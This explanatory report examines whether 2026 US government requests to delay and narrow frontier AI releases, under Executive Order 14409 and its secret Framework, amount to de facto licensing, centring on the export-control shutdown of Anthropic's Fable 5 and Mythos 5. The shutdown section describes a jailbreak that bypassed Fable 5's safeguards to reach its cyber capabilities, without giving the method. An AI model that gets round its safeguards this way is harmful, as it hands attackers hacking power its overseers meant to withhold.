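# Do government requests for limited AI releases amount to licensing?

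## What are licensing, nationalisation and a voluntary request?

In 2026 the United States government began asking developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to delay or narrow some launches, and to agree with officials on which customers would get a new model first. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give a federal agency access to major new models before release, and the government extended this practice to more companies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump formalised the arrangement in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which then took two models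 offline for all customers worldwide. Critics concluded that the government had begun to license AI without a law that allows it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the scheme "'voluntary' in name only", while the White House maintains that companies decide for themselves.

The administration and its critics disagree partly because the administration uses "licensing" to mean a legal requirement, while its critics use it to mean a practice. Both can be right in their own sense of the term, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

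### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use. The label is relative, so a model can lose it when a rival launches something better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American developers, according to the Center for American Progress.

The executive order concerns a different category, the covered frontier model, which is a model that the National Security Agency (NSA) places above a classified threshold of cyber capability (roughly, skill at finding software flaws and breaking into systems). The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model could be the best in the world at chemistry and still not be covered. The order leaves officials to set the threshold, a gap that the Congressional Research Service pointed out to legislators in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).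 The voluntary procedure for covered models, the Framework, dates from August 2026, and the administration has not published it.

A limited release is a launch open only to selected customers, before or instead of general availability. Developers have their own reasons to limit a release. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected cybersecurity partners through its Project Glasswing programme, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company originally decided for itself whom to include. A limited release is therefore not evidence of government control unless we know who wanted it limited.

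The organisations that get a model early are called "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define either. The order also doesn't limit how long "early" access may last, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* observes, so a limited release could in principle go on indefinitely.

A recipient may lawfully decline a request but has a legal duty to obey an order. When a police officer at the roadside asks "May I search the car?", that is often a request the driver can refuse, while "Step out of the car" is an order. Many drivers agree to the search anyway, because the officer has authority and might find another reason to keep them there. Much of the argument over AI releases concerns similar requests, made by officials who have other powers.

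A notification is a duty to tell the authorities something, but not to wait for their consent. For example, Americans who want to dig a hole for a fence post generally have to call a national number a few days ahead so that utility companies can mark their buried pipes and cables. The callers may have to wait before digging, and may learn that a pipe or cable is in the way, but the decision to dig remains theirs.

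A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. For example, people may not drive until an examiner has passed them. Under de facto licensing, developers must in practice get official consent even though no law requires it.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership, or of the rights that go with ownership, to the state. When Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, the state took over choosing the managers and running the trains, and became responsible for the losses. Under a licence, the owner keeps these powers and responsibilities. For example, a landlord who needs a city permit to let a flat still owns it, collects the rent and can sell it to anyone. Including rights in the definition matters for AI because a government can acquire some of them, such as the right to decide who uses a product first, without buying any shares.

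### Two tests

Under the compulsion test, a request is voluntary if the developer could refuse it and bear the consequences. Only the extra harm from refusing the government counts, such as a fine, a ban, a cancelled federal contract or a hostile investigation. Ordinary commercial risk does not count, since the developer would face it anyway. Losing a favour usually does not count either. A company that turns down a free security check by NSA specialists misses something useful but is no worse off than before the offer. The distinction is less clear when every competitor enjoys the favour and customers start to expect it.

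Companies differ in how much they can bear. A large developer would absorb a month's delay that could put a start-up with one product out of business, and a firm that sells heavily to federal agencies has more to lose from displeasing officials. It also matters whether the government holds a backstop power, meaning a legal power it can use if a developer refuses. Such a power makes refusal riskier even while officials are not using it.

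Compliance by itself is weak evidence that a firm was compelled, because the firm might have done the same thing anyway. Just Security notes that industries often sign up to voluntary regulation for self-interested reasons, and the leading AI firms may welcome a partnership that helps to keep smaller rivals out. Grudging compliance is somewhat better evidence, as when OpenAI accepted a limited release in June 2026 but objected to this kind of process as "the long-term default" (quoted in Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

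What happened after a refusal is better evidence still. According to an official's account cited in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its new models before the Commerce Department acted. The Center for American Progress regards the episode as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". One case is a weak basis for predicting the consequences of another refusal, particularly as the government was already feuding with Anthropic over military use of its models. Even so, other developers had to take the episode into account in their plans.

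The licensing test is a count of features. A working licence has six:

1. A defined class of products, so that a developer can tell in advance whether the rule applies.
2. A bar on release until an official clears the product. Silence means no.
3. An official decision, in which somebody with authority says yes or no.
4. A stated standard that the product has to meet.
5. A penalty for going ahead without clearance.
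6. A way to challenge refusal, before a court or a higher official.

The bar and the penalty bind the developer, while the defined class, the stated standard and the right of challenge mostly bind the official, who has to treat like cases alike and give reasons that someone else can check. Secrecy weakens the limits on the official. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for AI. His complaint was both that outsiders cannot see the standard and that nobody has to follow it.

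A scheme's score on the licensing test therefore doesn't determine how much it compels. The table compares a true licence with a high-scoring scheme that compels nobody and a low-scoring one that compels a great deal.

| | Driving licence | US copyright registration | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined class | Yes: motor vehicles on public roads | Yes: original creative works | No: two named models from one company |
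| Bar until cleared | Yes | No | Yes, on access by foreign nationals |
| Official decision | Yes | Yes | Yes: grant or refusal of an export licence |
| Stated standard | Yes | Yes | None that the letter explained |
| Penalty for going ahead | Yes | No | Yes, under export control law |
| Way to challenge refusal | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Could one go ahead without it at a bearable cost? | No | Yes | No |

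Copyright registration follows a procedure much like licensing, but an author can sell a book without it. To register, the author files a form, pays a fee and sends in a copy of the work. An examiner applies published rules and may refuse registration, and the author may ask the office to reconsider. People register because it brings advantages, such as the ability to sue infringers in federal court. Some officials wanted a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would get first access but have no power to block a release, according to a New York Times report that Axios relayed in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

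The letter to Anthropic is the opposite case. It was what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department confidentially tells one company in writing that a named export now needs a licence. It therefore imposed a licence requirement in the strict legal sense, and Anthropic could not easily refuse. But the letter covered only "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it cited a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models enabled. A rival developer who read the letter could not have learned whether its own next model needed a licence, or what it would have to do to get one.

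Transformer was therefore a little hasty in June when it wrote that the shutdown had "effectively established a licensing regime". A single order shows that the government can stop a release, but a regime exists only if later developers face the same demand. The same article complained that the decision came after launch and without formal testing or agreed thresholds, so by its own account most of the features that restrain officials were missing. The Center for American Progress put the critics' case more carefully: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." This claim about a pattern must meet both tests. Refusing must have consequences that developers cannot bear, and official consent must have become a regular condition of release.

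The tests can also give different results when a rule isn't enforced. A town may require a permit for yard sales, with a form, a published rule, a fine and an appeal, and never fine anyone. The requirement has all six features on paper, but residents ignore it.

### Four levers

The government's requests to AI developers in 2026 fall under four levers:

- Release shaping is asking a developer to delay, stage or narrow a launch, as when OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the administration's request, in the Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast carried as *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).
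- Partner selection is a say over which organisations become trusted partners, and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that the developers' partner lists would need government approval.
- Capability review is government testing of what a model can do before release, the subject of agreements that the Commerce Department announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, as Axios reported.
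- Priority access is earlier or fuller use of a model for the state, or for users it favours, than for the public, and the administration was already seeking wider access to Mythos in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

Not all of these levers resemble licensing. Release shaping comes closest, because a launch that waits until officials are satisfied looks much like a bar on release. Capability review need not delay a launch if government testers work alongside the developer's own. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave a federal standards agency access to major new models both before and after their public release. Developers can give that kind of access and still launch on their own schedule. Capability review becomes part of a licence only if a bad result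 can keep the product off the market.

Partner selection fits the model of a licence less neatly. Most licensing officials decide whether a product or person is fit, then leave the choice of customers to the seller. Priority access fits even less well, because licensing officials don't usually ask to use what they license. Three days after the executive order, a presidential memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". If the agencies obtain that access by contract, on terms the developer could turn down, they are ordinary customers. If they can insist on it, their right is closer to an owner's, and the comparison with nationalisation begins to have some force.

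Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress says the requests amount to de facto licensing, a view he still held in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Transformer agrees, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) at least doubts that the process is voluntary. The White House disagrees. An official told CNBC that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", Quartz reported, and the outgoing adviser Sriram Krishnan promised in PYMNTS' *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* that AI would get no equivalent of the agency that approves new drugs. A second contributor to Just Security also regards the review as non-binding and considers that its main weakness.

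## What does the 2026 executive order ask AI developers to do?

The White House's claim that developers decide for themselves depends on section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which is under 400 words long. President Trump used it to direct officials to develop a secret test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a procedure through which developers could show the government their strongest models before releasing them. By itself, section 3 does not require developers to do anything. It also leaves much unspecified, including how a model shown to the government is then released to the public.

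### Testing before the order

The federal government had already been testing unreleased models for two years, under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the Commerce Department's AI centre in 2024. The centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no power to keep a product off the market. In a capability review, testers typically set a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and measure how far it gets.

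By the time the Commerce Department extended the agreements to three more developers on 5 May 2026, the White House was considering a stronger measure, though only for models that governments use. Axios reported that the White House cyber office was working on a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them.

According to The Next Web, a draft executive order went further, proposing a mandatory 90-day review before release and giving the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump called off the signing ceremony on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", and signed a narrower version on 2 June.

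### Section 3 step by step

Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce the test and the procedure in consultation with White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

The Federal Register text calls the test a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models. Officials set a threshold of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA director decides which models cross it and become covered frontier models. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director (who runs the White House cyber office), the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. That list includes nobody from CAISI or NIST, although CAISI was the agency that already had testing agreements with developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew its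 clients' attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

Officials have some reason to keep the benchmark secret. If they published it, attackers would learn which skills worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But while it is secret, a developer can't work out alone whether its next model will reach the threshold. Another law firm's note, Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public. Under the American order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

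Designation by itself requires nothing of the developer. The procedure then consists of things that developers "would be able to" do:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

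The phrase "would be able to" describes an offer, and a developer that ignored all of this would not break any rule in the order.

The conditions on the government's access mainly protect the developer, which could lose its lead if someone stole a copy of its unreleased model. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure, how officials may use the model, and insider risk (theft or leaks by people with authorised access). The order is much vaguer about what the access is for. Section 3 does not mention a report on the model, a pass mark or a right for officials to object to its release. Readers have to infer from the benchmarking clause that the government will review the model's capabilities.

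The purpose of the trusted partners is clearer. They are to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and section 2 of the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that officials should help to get such tools. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it makes sense to give defenders access first. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements between the company and officials over whom to choose.

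Section 3 ends with the disclaimer of any licensing requirement.

### When the 30 days run

The order counts the 30 days for government access back from the day on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", not from public release. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Much of the coverage got the 30 days wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts the government's access "30 days before they plan to release the models to the public", and Fortune (2026) similarly described a review of up to 30 days before models "launch".

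The order contains no date for general release and no provision on who decides when the trusted partners' head start ends. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 September and the government uses all 30 days. The other trusted partners, perhaps a bank and an electricity company, would get the model on 1 October. The public might get it a week later or the following spring. People commonly misread the order as giving everyone access on 1 October.

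The misreading therefore makes the scheme look both stricter and milder than it is. The order asks for no minimum wait before a public launch, since "up to 30 days" could mean two days, but it also does not cap the total delay at 30 days.

Trump's order also assumes that developers will stage their launches, though it never explicitly asks them to. Its timetable counts back from the release to trusted partners, and a developer that planned to launch to everybody at once would have no such release.

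The White House may have caused some of the confusion. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises a White House fact sheet on the order. According to that summary, the government and the trusted partners together get up to 30 days of early access before the public does. That would limit the whole delay to 30 days, which would be much better for developers. A fact sheet cannot amend an executive order, but officials might still run the scheme that way.

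How much the review delays a launch also depends on when the review begins. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to share models that were nearly ready for the public, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Testing is better at that stage because an early version may behave quite differently from the finished product. But a month-long review is also more likely to delay the launch then, because developers can keep working on an early version while it is being reviewed.

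### The unpublished Framework

The Framework, the procedure that officials designed under section 3, ought to answer many of these questions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, Fortune reported, citing Politico. On 3 August a White House official announced that the Framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the same official described being in talks with "many more" companies than those three.

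The next day, staff presented the text to representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Gao. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that a month later the companies were "essentially relying on memory". Companies that officials had not invited knew even less, and Semafor reported fears in the industry that they would stay out of the review as a result.

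Outsiders know the Framework's contents only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. These people told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. (A closed model stays under its developer's control, whereas anyone can download an open one.) The Framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The order's definition is based on cyber capability alone and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The reported definition is narrower because it leaves out open models, but it may also be broader because "national security risks" could cover a great deal besides hacking.

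Even the exclusion of open models may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open models.

Axios also reported that during the review the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". The nonprofit Protect Democracy interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If that is right, taking part would be a real burden, because a developer's engineers usually keep testing and fixing a model until the day it launches. If Axios's sources meant government employees, the limit is an ordinary security precaution. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is correct without the text.

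The White House had also not put any one office in charge of the review, which officials from several parts of the administration would carry out. In September, Axios's sources were still unsure how a company should approach the government and who would examine its model.

### Requests for publication

The order does not require officials to publish the Framework or to keep it secret, since the word "classified" applies to the benchmarking and does not appear in the clause on the voluntary procedure. In August, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only companies taking part would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

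On 4 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy within 30 days. In their letter, included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) from Sen. Mark Warner's office, they asked what standards officials use to judge a model dangerous, which laws officials rely on when they restrict one, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. They did not specifically request the Framework's text. Known standards, a legal basis and a way to contest decisions are the features of a licence that protect the applicant.

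A coalition of 28 organisations asked for the Framework's text on 9 September. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In their letter, published as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they conceded that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that officials still had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also worried that a rulebook known only to the largest companies would put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. In October, two Democratic senators raised a related concern by asking how far the industry had influenced the Framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

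In August, Protect Democracy filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the Framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It received nothing and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the Framework appears to be unclassified, because the order classifies only the benchmarking and officials had already shown the Framework to private companies.

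The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records and withheld all 60 pages. One record is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

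The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for that document. Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or someone classified the document later. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government, which does not fit well with officials having presented the text to a roomful of companies. As of early November 2026, the administration had not published any of the document.

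### The licensing test, applied to the text

Since the Framework is secret, only the order itself can be held up against the six features of a working licence.

| Feature | What the order contains | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined class | Covered frontier models, above a threshold that outsiders cannot see | In part |
| Bar until cleared | Nothing | No |
| Official decision | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, but nobody decides whether it may launch | In part |
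| Stated standard | No standard for release | No |
| Penalty for going ahead | Nothing | No |
| Way to challenge refusal | Nothing, and section 5 denies that the order creates any enforceable right | No |

Even copyright registration, which is voluntary, has more of these features than the order does. So the order, as worded, does not create a licence or anything close to one.

Some of the gaps are harmless only while the scheme is really voluntary. Developers don't need a way to appeal a refusal if no official has the power to issue one. But if officials started holding back launches in practice, developers would have no standard in the order to cite and no procedure for contesting the decision.

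### Does the disclaimer settle the matter?

There is a good case that the order's framework is voluntary. The law firm note *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) calls the order "light-touch", and the wording supports that description. The disclaimer covers the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. If The Next Web's account is right, Trump also rejected a mandatory version, which suggests that "voluntary" was a deliberate choice. An official who cited section 3 to try to block a launch would contradict that section.

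But the disclaimer is only an instruction on how to read section 3. A president generally needs a statute to make private companies get a licence, so the clause mostly gives up a power that the order could not have created alone. It does not restrict powers that come from elsewhere, and section 5 expressly preserves departments' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Section 5 also rules out enforceable rights, so a developer could not win in court merely by citing the disclaimer.

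Critics use the secrecy to make a different argument. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and feared that it would be more burdensome than anything under President Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected to the secrecy, although it wants enforceable rules for advanced AI: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) makes the strongest accusation, that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products".

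Nothing in the order supports so strong a claim, and secrecy alone can't establish it, because a confidential invitation can still be easy to decline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a better argument that doesn't depend on the order's text. She told Gao that the scheme amounts to "soft compliance", because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Her argument is a prediction about how officials behave, so it has to be tested against what they did to particular companies.

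Secrecy does weaken the White House's case, though. A developer may be free to stay out of the Framework yet have much less freedom after joining. Before it learns that officials would like more time, it may have signed a nondisclosure agreement, restricted its own engineers' access to the model and accepted a joint list of partners. The order doesn't specify whether the developer could then withdraw and launch on its own schedule, which is the most important thing to know about a voluntary procedure. If the seven pages do give developers that right, the White House could easily support its case by publishing the relevant paragraph.

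## Why were Anthropic's models taken offline in June 2026?

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models ten days after Trump signed the executive order and seven weeks before officials finished the Framework. It was the first time the department had forced a developer to withdraw frontier models, and they were offline for nearly three weeks. Officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the reason. The case can be evidence about later requests only if we know what Anthropic refused and how the government responded.

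### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block any that look like hacking (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

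Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic also said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had tested Fable 5 with the company and approved its release.

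The events that led to the models being taken offline began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

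The rest happened on Friday 12 June (all times are Eastern):

1. Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model, by an official's account. People on Anthropic's side say that they had no warning before the afternoon.
2. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government phoned to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
3. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
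4. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text obtained by Bloomberg (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Toronto. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would deploy the models, and that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Export control experts questioned whether the law he relied on covers models used over the internet.

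The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to come down, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. Transformer had guessed this at the time, arguing that officials were using export controls to block Fable for both Americans and foreigners.

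### The disputed flaw

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. It argued that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create that power with a fair and transparent process.

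Officials thought the flaw was much more serious. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

The published evidence favours Anthropic. The company later reran the tasks from Amazon's report using other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. The most worrying task was to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on it succeeded. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that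 the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Officials say they ran their own tests but have not published any that contradict this evidence.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that they brought changes the company hoped would settle the matter, but that CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate.

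On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex, a form of partner selection. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

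The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic had made two kinds of concession. The technical one was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified a shutdown.

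As its other concession, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In the letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

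In its own announcement, Anthropic made four more detailed commitments:

- Early access: government testers would get models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside them.
- Information: Anthropic would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
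- Research: it would set up teams to work on shared priorities and give the government a significant amount of computing power.
- A common standard: it would help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years, but the commitments in Lutnick's letter came with a new threat attached. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the "protocols" in that letter include the early access Anthropic announced. If they do, Anthropic can no longer safely decline a capability review that the executive order leaves optional for everyone else.

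Lutnick's description of the talks also sounded like licensing. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

### A real emergency?

The best evidence that officials were truly alarmed comes from a test with US intelligence agencies rather than from Amazon. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, though that did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. Senator Mark Warner went further at a hearing on 11 June, the same day as Jassy's call. Citing the head of the NSA, he said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Officials who believed that would have worried about any report that the public could reach Mythos's abilities through Fable,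 even if the demonstration was unimpressive.

But the jailbreak explains only part of what they did. It bypassed Fable's safeguards, yet Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5, which partners were already using with fewer safeguards. He took no action against the other models that could do what Amazon had made Fable do. An administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That is a reason to worry about Mythos's general abilities rather than the jailbreak.

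An earlier dispute over who could use Mythos better explains the wider order. Weeks before, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get access, and the administration had approved it. The company then disclosed about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarised. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the firm's access when the government asked. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, as reported in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat.

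According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to do something they already had in mind. But the story relied on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never mentioned this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

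### Punishment for a refusal?

Much of the evidence that a refusal led to the order comes from officials. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly issued the controls after he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials called the controls a last resort. Administration officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, even though the order's procedure was voluntary and officials had not yet written it.

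A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to pull Fable within 90 minutes. The two accounts could both be true if Anthropic was willing to repair the model but not to withdraw it. The timing supports this reading, because the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. and Anthropic still had both models online when the letter arrived almost three hours later.

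The order followed Anthropic's refusal the same day, but that doesn't make it a punishment. A fire inspector who asks a restaurant owner to close the kitchen, and orders it closed when the owner refuses, may care only about preventing a fire. We would suspect a punishment if the inspector kept the kitchen closed after the repairs or wanted promises about the owner's next restaurant.

On the first point, the government behaved much like an honest inspector. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. They did so within three weeks. The government departed from that role on the second point, since the final terms extended to models that Anthropic had not yet built. Some in Washington seem to have wanted deference as much as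 a fix. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect safeguards were impossible, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

### An older quarrel?

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since the winter. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or an extreme concern for security. Two days after the shutdown, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth boasted in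 a post that he had thrown Anthropic out of his department and added, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Fortune (2026) called the post a victory lap.

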